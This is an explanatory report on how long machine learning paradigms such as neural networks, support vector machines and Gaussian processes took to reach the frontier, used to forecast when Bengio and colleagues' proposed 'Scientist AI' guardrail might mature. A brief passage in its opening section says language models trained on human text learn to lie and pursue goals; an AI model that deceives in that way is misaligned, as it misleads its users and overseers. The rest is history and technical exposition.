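# How long alternative machine learning paradigms take to reach the frontier, and what that implies for Scientist AI

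## What a reference class is and how maturation time is measured

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. A paradigm is a general way of building such programs, with its own kind of model, its own training method and usually its own research community. Neural networks are the paradigm behind today's leading AI systems. Other paradigms include kernel methods, which judge a new example by how closely it resembles stored ones, and Gaussian processes, which attach a margin of error to every prediction. Some paradigms went from a first working demonstration to the best results in their field within six years, others took more than twenty, and a few have not reached that point after thirty.

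Some researchers think that the most capable current AI systems are on the way to becoming dangerous, and that a different kind of system should replace or supervise them. These waits matter because the new system would have to mature before the existing ones become too dangerous to control. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped develop modern neural networks, leads one such effort. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that estimates how probable statements about the world are and has no goals of its own. They did not claim to know that it would arrive in time, and wrote that shorter-term steps with weaker safety assurances might be all that anyone can manage before uncontrolled AI becomes a near-term risk. Past paradigms cannot settle whether it will, but they can give a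 starting range of plausible waits.

### Some basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. For example, a network that classifies photographs takes in pixel values and outputs scores for labels such as "cat" and "dog". What a network does depends almost entirely on its weights.

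Gradient descent is the standard way of finding good weights. The training program starts from random values, runs some examples through the network and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes make up the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands or millions of times. Backpropagation makes this practical by working backwards from the output layer and reusing intermediate results, so that one backward pass yields the slopes for all the weights.

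A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring answers. It lets rival groups compare their systems, and the published scores give historians a dated record of results.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. People wrote most of the training text, so the model learns to continue a passage roughly as a person would. Bengio and colleagues see this as a problem because people lie, make mistakes and pursue goals, and a model that imitates human writing well will learn to do the same.

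A posterior is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner assigns to competing hypotheses after seeing the data. Suppose a doctor thinks two explanations of a fever are equally likely, and a blood test comes back positive. The first explanation would produce a positive result 80% of the time and the second only 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well the explanation predicted the result, then rescales so that the total is one. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to a posterior of 80% and 20%. The doctor can now forecast without choosing between the explanations. If recovery within a week has a probability of 90% under the first and 30% under the second, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. Nobody can do these sums exactly for every theory that might explain a large body of scientific data, and this is the main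 technical obstacle for large Bayesian systems.

### The 2025 outline of Scientist AI

The proposal scales up the doctor's procedure. Bengio and colleagues describe a world model that generates cause-and-effect theories to explain a set of observations, in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine then takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. The exact calculation is infeasible, so a neural network approximates it, and they expect the approximation to improve as computing power grows. To address the imitation problem, the system treats "someone wrote that X" as an observation and "X is true" as a hidden cause that it must infer. In the short term, they would fine-tune an existing frontier model, which means training it further at modest cost, to serve as a guardrail, a separate predictor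 that estimates the harm of an AI agent's proposed action and can block it. In the longer term, they would train a new system from scratch on the full Bayesian objective, with stronger safety guarantees. The design has changed since then, but these two routes already suggest that a single forecast will not be enough, because replacing a finished model is a much larger job than adapting one.

### Forecasting from similar cases

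One way to estimate how long either route will take is to list the remaining steps and add up the time for each, but people are bad at this. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for the American defence research agency, distinguished singular information, about the case at hand, from distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. Forecasters rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable. This leads to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier deadlines. Part of the cause is that many things must all go right. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Each mishap may be unlikely, but with ten independent hazards of 10%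 each, the chance of avoiding all ten is only about 35%.

Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. The past projects used to answer that question form the reference class. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman's own career. A team in Israel that was writing a new high-school curriculum estimated that it needed between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. The team finished eight years later. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls a figure of this kind a baseline prediction, the one to make when you know nothing about a case except its category. He also concedes that the expert's survey was informal, so the story illustrates the method but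 is weak evidence for it. An average over only the machine learning paradigms that succeeded would leave out the ones that failed, just as the range of seven to ten years leaves out the 40% of teams that gave up.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, gave the idea a statistical basis using records of finished infrastructure projects. In his database, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, after inflation. He argues that bad data and crude models cannot be the main explanation, because the errors they cause would scatter around zero and shrink over the decades as methods improved, and the errors in his records did neither. In his procedure, the forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and places the new project within that spread.

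The last step leaves room for what is special about a case, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for how much room:

forecast = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the actual outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If he can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 0.6, and he should lower his forecast to 8,800. If ρ is zero, he should predict 4,000, however much he likes the book. Insight into the case also narrows the range of plausible outcomes less than one would think. Under standard statistical assumptions, it multiplies the width of the range by √(1 − ρ²), so a ρ of 0.4 still leaves 92% of it.

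For machine learning paradigms, ρ is a guess. There is little reason to think it is high, since able researchers have confidently backed both paradigms that succeeded and paradigms that failed. A forecast for Scientist AI should therefore stay close to the record of comparable paradigms, with a range nearly as wide as theirs, even if the technical case for its design is persuasive.

It is less clear how far to trust the method outside construction. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found a generally favourable record with exceptions, including a large Danish public project where the method did not improve the cost estimates. It cites an earlier review that found no statistically validated tests of the method outside engineering projects. Some critics also object that past frequencies capture known risks but not unprecedented ones.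 This objection is stronger for research than for railways, because the central idea of a research programme may turn out not to work.

### One case, many classes

A forecaster who accepts the method still has to decide which past cases count as similar. The choice matters because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Philosophers had mostly treated this problem as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts. Other versions seem to escape it, but he criticises them as too uninformative to be real theories of probability.

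Scientist AI could defensibly be placed in several reference classes, which together support almost any answer from a few years to never. Its inference machine is a neural network, and neural networks took decades to reach the frontier. It is also meant to estimate the posterior, like Gaussian processes, which worked early and then struggled with large datasets. The guardrail version would be added to a system that already works, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, reached the frontier in much this way. Bengio and colleagues also suggest building on generative flow networks, a young technique for producing candidates in proportion to a score. That makes Scientist AI comparable to diffusion models, the image generators that took only six years.

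Narrowing the reference class to closer matches does not solve the forecaster's problem, because it leaves fewer cases to learn from. In Kahneman and Tversky's publishing example, all hard-cover novels make a large class but a poor comparison, while the same author's earlier books make a close comparison but may be too few to include an outcome like the new book's. In a later study of 52 projects, discussed by Cantarelli and colleagues, matching on more features made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because each class contained fewer projects.

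Reference classes are hardest to find for novel technology. Kahneman and Tversky named the time a new product takes to reach the market as a quantity for which a class is difficult to find, and Flyvbjerg makes a similar concession about unfamiliar technologies. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have no completed plants to compare with. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, one group of these engineers recommends using other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. Past machine learning paradigms are a similar substitute for Scientist AI, and how comparable each one is depends on what held it back. If neural networks were delayed mainly because they needed data and computing power that did not exist then but do now, their long delay is weak evidence about a new paradigm in 2026. If a paradigm stalled because its calculations grew too fast with the amount of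 data, a new Bayesian system may well have the same problem. An average over cases hides this distinction, so the causes of each delay matter as much as its length.

### When the clock starts and stops

Maturation time is the number of years from a paradigm's first working demonstration in recognisable form to the first time it matched or beat the best rival on a test its field treated as central. A demonstration counts as working if a system ran and learned something, so a proposal is not enough. It counts as recognisable if today's practitioners would see their own model and training method in it. The same rule applies to every paradigm so that their maturation times can be compared.

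The choice of start date can greatly change the measured maturation time, as backpropagation shows. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the underlying method of computing slopes in his 1970 master's thesis, as a way of tracking rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied the idea to fitting predictive models in the behavioural sciences in his 1974 doctoral thesis. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated that it could train neural networks with hidden layers to form useful internal representations. If the finish is 2012, when a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, maturation took 42, 38 or 26 years, depending on the start date. Under the rule, the start date is 1986, because that year's demonstration was the first to combine the model and the training method in the form that later researchers used.

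Others could reasonably disagree about when to start the clock. A sceptic about Scientist AI could make new paradigms look slow by choosing an early start date, and an enthusiast could make them look fast by starting at the latest relaunch of an old idea. Under the rule, the 2025 outline does not start the clock for Scientist AI, because it is a research plan, argued without equations, and describes no finished system.

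Setting the finish date involves a similar choice. Winning one central test is a much smaller achievement than dominating a field, where most practitioners have switched and the old methods survive in niches. Energy technologies illustrate the gap. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* covers sixteen technologies and finds that the early period, before widespread commercial use, lasted 22 years on average. According to the website Resilience, a 2018 study led by Robert Gross of Imperial College London found that four power-generation technologies took 43 years on average to become well established, and even then they were not dominant. The two studies cover different sets of technologies, so the 21-year difference does not cleanly measure the time between the two stages. It does show that a figure for how long a technology takes means little without a definition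 of what the technology had to achieve.

The first win is the better finish date for machine learning because a published score fixes it to a year, whereas historians can differ by a decade on when a paradigm became dominant. The drawback is that using the first win makes every wait look short. How much this matters for Scientist AI depends on its use. A guardrail would only have to match the best available predictor of harmful actions, and one good result on a respected test might be enough for a developer to adopt it. A replacement for frontier AI would have to match the frontier models of the year it arrives on the full range of tasks, and those models will be stronger than the ones its designers had in mind when they began.

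## Why neural networks took from 1986 to 2012

In 1986, neural networks with hidden layers learned to solve small puzzles. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs, and over the next year or two most of the computer vision community switched to neural networks. AlexNet learned by the same basic method as the networks of 1986. In between, computers became far faster, labelled datasets grew more than a hundredfold, and researchers found a few better techniques. How much we can infer about newer paradigms from this 26-year wait depends on how much each of these three changes contributed.

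### How backpropagation works

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described backpropagation for networks that pass signals from an input layer through any number of hidden layers to an output layer.

The program first runs the network forwards. Each unit j squashes its total input, xⱼ, into a number between 0 and 1. Here yᵢ is the output of unit i below it and wⱼᵢ is the weight on their connection:

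xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢwⱼᵢ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

When the output units have their values, the program computes the error E, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs y and the desired outputs d.

It then works backwards. For each output unit it calculates how fast the error changes with the unit's total input. This rate, written δ here, is the gap between actual and desired output times the slope of the squashing function:

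δⱼ = (yⱼ − dⱼ) · yⱼ(1 − yⱼ)

The slope for any weight leading into the unit is then just δⱼyᵢ. A hidden unit has no desired output of its own, so the program finds its δ by adding up its effects on all the units it feeds:

δᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) · Σⱼ δⱼwⱼᵢ

It repeats this step for each layer down to the input, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights.

In a small example network, one input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds one output unit. The input is 1, the lower weight is 0, the upper weight is 1 and the desired output is 1. The hidden unit receives 0 and outputs 0.5, and the output unit receives 0.5 and outputs about 0.62. The backward pass starts at the output unit, where δ is about −0.089, so the slope for the upper weight is −0.089 × 0.5, or about −0.044. For the hidden unit, δ is 0.25 × −0.089 × 1, or about −0.022, which is also the slope for the lower weight because the input is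 1. Both slopes are negative, so the program raises both weights, the upper one by twice as much.

Without backpropagation, a programmer could change one weight slightly, rerun the network to see whether the error fell, and repeat this for every weight. That would be impractical for AlexNet, which had 60 million weights.

Rumelhart and colleagues tested backpropagation on very small problems. One network learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, using two hidden units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. Another learned family relationships among 24 people. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right, and some of its hidden units represented a person's generation or branch of the family, neither of which was encoded in the input. Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find the best weights, but they reported that networks with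 a few more connections than they needed rarely got stuck with bad ones.

### Reading digits

Handwriting recognition was the first practical success. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained a network on 7,291 small greyscale images of handwritten digits from American zip codes. They used a convolutional design, in which each unit processes a small patch of the image and units for different patches share the same weights. A detector that learns to find a vertical stroke in one corner can therefore find it anywhere. Sharing weights kept their number down to 9,760 for about 1,000 units. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 5.0% of 2,007 test digits but only 0.14% of its training digits, which suggests it had partly memorised them.

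LeNet-5, which LeCun, Bengio and two colleagues described in 1998, had about 60,000 weights and misread fewer than 1% of the test digits in MNIST, a larger digit collection that became a standard benchmark. The manufacturer NCR had already built Bell Labs digit recognition into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM.

Digit reading is a poor test of when neural networks matured, because doing well on it did not set them apart from other methods. By that test, they would have matured in about ten years. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on 45 interviews and about 90,000 papers, found that several families of methods were reasonably competitive on accuracy in the 1990s and 2000s, including support vector machines, the main rival to neural networks.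 Digits are also unusually easy to read, since there are only ten of them, on plain backgrounds. Few people expected the same approach to work on photographs.

### Why extra layers did not help

Adding layers should have let networks learn more complicated things, but networks with many layers learned slowly or badly, and by the 1990s many machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. In his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Sepp Hochreiter identified the main reason these networks learned poorly, which researchers now call the vanishing gradient problem.

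The formula for a hidden unit's δ multiplies the signal from above by a weight and by the slope y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. Suppose each layer has one unit, every weight is 1 and every slope is at its maximum. The signal shrinks to a quarter at each layer, and after ten layers it is 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size. The top layers then learn at a normal pace while the bottom layers hardly change. A unit whose output is close to 0 or 1 shrinks the signal much more, because at an output of 0.98 the slope is only 0.02. Large weights can instead make the signal grow. With weights of 8 and the same slopes of 0.25, it doubles at each layer and is about a thousand times its original size after ten, which makes training unstable.

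Hochreiter focused mainly on recurrent networks, which process a sequence by feeding their own outputs back in at each step. Rumelhart and colleagues had pointed out that such a network is equivalent to a layered one with a layer for every time step. Training a recurrent network on a 100-word passage is therefore like training a 100-layer network.

The choice of activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output, mattered a great deal, and so did the starting weights. Researchers knew from the beginning that these weights had to be random, because units that start out identical receive identical updates and never learn different things. They knew less about how large the weights should be in a deep network.

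Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto found a way round the problem in 2006. Hinton's *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings* explains that researchers first train a layered model, called a belief net, to generate data resembling its examples, which needs no labels. The features it learns become the starting weights of an ordinary network, and backpropagation then adjusts them using a smaller set of labelled examples. The 2006 network misread 1.25% of MNIST digits. LeNet-5 had already done better, but its design used the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together. The 2006 network did not use this, and would have done equally well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

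Pre-training showed sceptics that deep networks could learn, but it turned out to be unnecessary. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues cut the error on the MNIST handwritten digits to 0.35% with a plain layered network and ordinary backpropagation. They trained it on many slightly deformed copies of the training digits, using a graphics card to handle the extra computation.

A better activation function also weakened the problem. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope for positive inputs is 1. In the ten-layer example with weights of 1, the signal now arrives at full strength. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported that a four-layer network trained on small colour photographs reached a training error of 25% six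 times faster with ReLUs than with a traditional squashing function. They also gave some units a positive starting bias, so that the ReLUs would begin on the side where the slope is 1. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint, they wrote that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights.

### Data and computing power

In the same prologue, they wrote that deep networks in the 1980s had lacked labelled data and computation. A network with millions of weights needs many examples, or it will memorise the ones it has instead of learning the general pattern. Until the late 2000s, labelled image collections held only tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009, grew to more than 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. They collected the images from the web and paid people to label them through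 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An annual contest began in 2010, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

Even 1.2 million images were too few to fix AlexNet's 60 million weights, because a label chosen from 1,000 categories supplies only about 10 bits of information per image. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained on random crops and mirror images of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in certain layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. The network overfitted badly when either technique was left out.

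The shortage of computing power was much larger. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications to classify one image, compared with about 64,000 for the 1989 digit network. Its training also processed about 108 million images, counting repeats, compared with 168,000. Multiplying these two ratios shows that training AlexNet took roughly seven million times as much computation. At the speed of the Sun workstation used to train the digit network in 1989, it would have taken about 60,000 years. Two consumer graphics cards finished it in five to six days.

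Graphics cards are good at training neural networks because they do many multiplications at once. According to Koch and Peterson, custom parallel chips for neural networks had been too expensive to be practical, and the breakthrough came in 2007, when Andrew Ng and students at Stanford showed that cards designed for video games could greatly speed up training.

Going from 60,000 years to less than a week in 23 years is equivalent to doubling the speed almost every year. At a steady rate, the same training run would have taken about six weeks in 2009, ten months in 2006 and eleven years in 2002. These figures are rough because growth was not steady. Those for the years before graphics cards were usable are probably too low for a single machine, although a rich laboratory could have spread the work over many. Researchers also need to train a network many times to get it right, so a run that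 takes ten months is close to useless.

### Speech and photographs

Neural networks succeeded at speech recognition slightly before they succeeded at recognizing photographs. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton began a summer project at Microsoft in 2009 to apply neural networks to transcribing speech. Within months, he and two graduate students matched a system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. Another of his students took the approach to Google, which soon used it on Android phones. The wait could therefore be put at 23 to 25 years. An end date of 2012 is easier to defend because it rests on a public contest in which every team was tested on the same hidden images.

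The contest scored a system by its top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among its five best guesses. AlexNet's entry scored 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The entry averaged seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images, so part of the margin came from averaging and extra data. A single AlexNet trained only on the contest images still scored 18.2%, eight points better than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

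Small refinements accounted for little of that lead. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that scaling each unit's output relative to its neighbours cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points, and letting adjacent summary regions overlap cut it by 0.3. Depth mattered even though each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the weights. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, by about two points.

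Neither fast hardware nor a large labelled dataset was enough without the other. In 2010, Cireşan's team used graphics cards to set a record on small images of digits, but this did not change how most of the field worked. The contestants of 2010 and 2011 had ImageNet but used hand-designed features, and the best published error on the 2010 images was still 25.7%. AlexNet was the first in this contest to combine a large labelled dataset with fast hardware, and its error on the same images was 17.0%. Koch and Peterson add that rival methods could not exploit graphics cards or larger datasets to the same extent. They conclude that deep learning took over because of data and hardware, without a major intellectual advance.

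### Rerunning the 1989 network

In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit network to see how much modern knowledge could improve it. The original images had been lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used training and test sets of the original sizes. His version made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. He then changed one or two things at a time without enlarging the network.

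| Network | Training images | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Plus a modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| Plus a modern version of gradient descent | 7,291 | 72 |
| Plus slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 32 |
| Rebuilt 1989 network with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the newer methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

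Newer methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, seven times as much data alone removed about a third, and the two together removed about 70%, or 58 errors. The methods account for 50 of those 58 if they are added first, but only 30 if the data is added first. The early steps in the table are also too small to support firm conclusions, since with about 80 errors a difference of ten could easily be chance.

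The biggest single improvement came from shifting the images by up to one pixel, an easy way to enlarge a small dataset. ReLUs, which were important to AlexNet, made little difference on their own, probably because the digit network was too shallow for vanishing gradients to be much of a problem. So the experiment does not measure how much newer methods helped deep networks.

Faster hardware made the other improvements practical, though it removed no errors directly because the network stayed the same size. Karpathy's laptop trained the original network in 90 seconds instead of three days, about 3,000 times faster. This is far below the four-million-fold gain for AlexNet because a tiny network leaves most of a modern chip idle. The newer methods needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken about 12 days in 1989. The run with 50,000 images used 100 passes through the data,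 which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months.

A researcher with modern knowledge could therefore have built a much better digit reader in 1989. Karpathy thought further large gains would have required a bigger network, and so a more powerful computer. Koch and Peterson quote his overall conclusion that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

### Benchmarks, funding and reputation

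According to Koch and Peterson, the American defence research agency DARPA funded AI for decades with little checking of results. Researchers built demonstrations on simple problems and promised that these would scale up. Much of the money disappeared when the expert systems of the 1980s, which were programs built from hand-written rules, disappointed their buyers. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, the year of the backpropagation paper, and reached its lowest point around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM. The revival of neural networks began just as grants were becoming harder to get, though neural networks had not caused the collapse.

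DARPA replaced its open-ended grants with contests. In 1985, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed that teams compete on data they had not seen, with the grant going to the team with the most accurate system. In the first speech contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules, and the following year it won by a wide margin. Similar contests spread to text and images. They helped neural networks in the long run because a method could win support by scoring well, even if nobody could explain why it worked.

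In the 1990s and 2000s, benchmarks were too small for neural networks to show their main advantage. Because methods scored similarly, researchers chose between them on other grounds, such as mathematical guarantees and how few examples a method needed. Neural networks did badly on both. They also took a lot of trial and error to train, so researchers could not be sure that a poor result was the method's fault. A few groups outside the traditional centres of AI, in Toronto, New York, Montreal and Lugano, continued to develop neural networks.

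Scepticism about neural networks lasted until the 2012 breakthrough. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in their prologue that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's team on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025) describes deep networks before 2012 as a marginal topic that many dismissed as impractical. The study followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over twenty years and found that those who had been successful before the shift were slower to adapt to it. This shows that established researchers stuck to familiar methods once the evidence was in, but not how much earlier the evidence would have arrived in a more welcoming field.

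### Whether it could have happened sooner

There is a good case that the field wasted many years. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Deep Learning*, claims that his Munich group published many of the ideas behind the deep learning revolution within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. He has a stake in who gets the credit, but Hochreiter's thesis does date from that period. A ReLU is simpler to compute than the function it replaced, and Karpathy's experiment shows that better training techniques would have helped even on the computers of 1989. With more funding and less prejudice, researchers might have found these techniques a decade or more earlier.

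The opposing case is that better techniques would not have been enough without more computing power and data. LeCun's 2019 talk to chip designers, *Deep Learning Hardware*, includes a slide titled "The History of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware". AlexNet's computing requirements support his view for most of the period. In 2002, a team that already knew all of AlexNet's techniques would still have needed about eleven years to train it on comparable equipment of the time, and ImageNet did not yet exist.

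The second answer is more convincing up to about 2006, and the first is partly convincing after that. Graphics cards were usable from 2007 and ImageNet from 2009, so a confident, well-funded team could probably have won by 2009 or 2010, two or three years early. To win before then, someone would have had to pay for millions of labels and a large cluster of machines when few researchers thought neural networks deserved either.

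## Why kernel methods and Gaussian processes arrived early and did not scale

In the early 1990s, when neural networks still lacked the data and hardware they needed, kernel methods matched them at reading handwritten digits within a few years of first being demonstrated. Kernel methods stayed competitive for most of two decades and fell behind in 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Gaussian processes, which use much of the same mathematics to make forecasts with error margins, entered machine learning in 1996 and have never led a major benchmark. They are the closest precedent for a system that computes a posterior, so it matters whether they fell short because of computing limits, which better hardware and algorithms can ease, or because of something in the method itself.

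### Kernels and support vector machines

A kernel is a function that takes two examples and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. For (1, 2) and (3, 1), it is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Squaring this gives 25, which is also the dot product of two longer lists. If each pair (a, b) becomes the triple (a², √2·ab, b²), the examples become (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), whose dot product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring the original dot product therefore gives the same result as building the new features and taking their dot product.

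The saving in computation grows quickly. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 entries, and there are about four billion ways to multiply four of them together, counting different orders separately. A kernel that raises the dot product of two images to the fourth power compares them on all of these products using 256 multiplications and a little extra arithmetic.

Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, used this shortcut to build what researchers now call a support vector machine. It separates two classes of examples with a boundary that is flat in the space of features but can be curved in terms of the original pixels. Many boundaries may separate the training examples, and the algorithm chooses the one with the widest empty margin on either side. It classifies a new example x by the sign of

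D(x) = Σₖ αₖyₖK(xₖ, x) + b

where xₖ is a training example, yₖ is its label (+1 or −1), K is the kernel, and training sets the weights αₖ and the constant b. Only the examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, get weights above zero. To read digits, the researchers trained ten of these machines, one for each digit against all the others, and picked the digit whose machine gave the highest output.

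Training finds the weights that maximise

Σₖ αₖ − ½ Σₖ Σₗ αₖαₗyₖyₗK(xₖ, xₗ)

with no weight below zero and the products αₖyₖ adding up to zero. This problem is convex, which here means that the expression has a single peak, and any method that keeps climbing will reach it.

Boser and colleagues explained why a classifier with four billion features need not memorise a few thousand training images. Deleting a training example that is not a support vector and retraining leaves the boundary unchanged, so the classifier still gets that example right. The expected error on new examples is therefore at most the share of training examples that are support vectors, however many features there are. In a later test with 60,000 training digits, the classifier for the digit 1 had 989 support vectors, which puts the limit at 1.6%. It made 14 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, or 0.14%.

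### How long support vector machines took

On one small dataset, the 1992 system was already about as good as a neural network. *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, by Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, reports that after training on 7,300 digits from real mail, the system misread 4.9% of 2,000 test digits, compared with 5.1% for a multi-layer network with a carefully designed structure. That is a difference of four digits, which is too small to be meaningful.

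*Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) provided a stronger test. The paper added a "soft margin", which lets the machine leave some training examples on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty, because real data contain mislabelled and ambiguous cases. On MNIST (60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits), the machine had an error rate of 1.1%, the same as LeNet 4, a convolutional network from the same laboratory.

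LeNet 4 was not the best network, though. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared the laboratory's methods on the same digits and reported error rates of 0.9% for the larger LeNet 5 and 0.7% for a committee of three LeNet 4 networks. They estimated the uncertainty in these rates at about 0.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the committee's lead. Both systems also trained on artificially distorted copies of the digits, which the support vector machine did not have. The finish date of 1995 holds if we compare only systems that learned from the same images. This report uses that date, which makes the maturation time three years.

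By a stricter standard, support vector machines reached the frontier in 2002, when *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines* (DeCoste and Schölkopf) reported the lowest MNIST error published up to then. The wait could therefore be anywhere from a few months to ten years, depending on the standard. DeCoste and Schölkopf trained a machine, made copies of its support vectors shifted by a pixel or two in various directions, and trained a second machine on the enlarged set. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) lists their best result as 0.56%. In Keysers's table, a support vector machine and a neural network share the best score for a single system, 0.42%.

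Part of the contrast with the 26 years for neural networks comes from the choice of test, since neural networks needed only about ten years on digits. Support vector machines also succeeded on other tasks. In a tutorial on the method, Burges listed applications to object, speaker and face recognition and to text classification, and found that support vector machines matched or beat their competitors in most cases.

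### Why three years were enough

Much of the work was already done by 1992. Cortes and Vapnik date the theory of widest-margin boundaries to 1965 and cite work on kernel-like functions from 1964. The three years were only the time it took to turn the first combination of these ideas, which already worked, into a competitive system.

Convexity made that step much easier. A support vector machine gives the same answer every time it trains on the same data, which spared researchers much of the trial and error that neural networks required. Boser and colleagues could use a standard optimisation routine from a public software library and had only a few choices to make, such as which power to use in the kernel.

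The datasets were also small enough for ordinary computers. Every experiment in the 1992 paper took less than an hour on a workstation. But a complete table of kernel values for 7,300 images would have needed about 430 megabytes, far more memory than such a machine usually had. The algorithm therefore processed the data in chunks, carrying forward only the support vectors and the examples that the current boundary misclassified. Training a support vector machine on MNIST took about 10 days on a Sun workstation, compared with 14 for LeNet 4 and 20 for LeNet 5.

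The machine also needed no knowledge of images. LeCun and colleagues remarked that it would have done just as well on scrambled pixels, which was also true of Hinton's 2006 network. Needing no such knowledge was impressive in 1995, because the researchers did not have to design a network around the problem, but it also meant that the machine made no use of how the pixels in a photograph are arranged.

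Early support vector machines were slower and used more memory than neural networks. The MNIST machine stored about 25,000 training digits and compared each new digit with them, which took two seconds and 11 megabytes of memory. LeNet 5 took 0.04 seconds and 0.24 megabytes. Burges and Schölkopf soon made a support vector machine 22 times faster, partly by replacing its support vectors with a smaller set. But LeCun and colleagues, who included Cortes and Vapnik, predicted in 1995 that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training databases did.

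### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process uses a kernel to forecast quantities and to say how uncertain each forecast is. The doctor in the earlier example had two explanations for a fever, whereas a Gaussian process considers infinitely many functions that might link inputs to outputs. The kernel expresses a prior belief that similar inputs have similar outputs, and observations then make some functions more probable and others less. Because every uncertainty in the model follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, without having to list the functions. Williams and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, gave the forecast for a new input x as

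mean = kᵀK⁻¹t

variance = C(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here C is the kernel and t is the list of observed outputs. K is a table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs, with a term for measurement noise added to its diagonal, and K⁻¹ is its inverse. The list k contains the kernel values between the new input and each training input.

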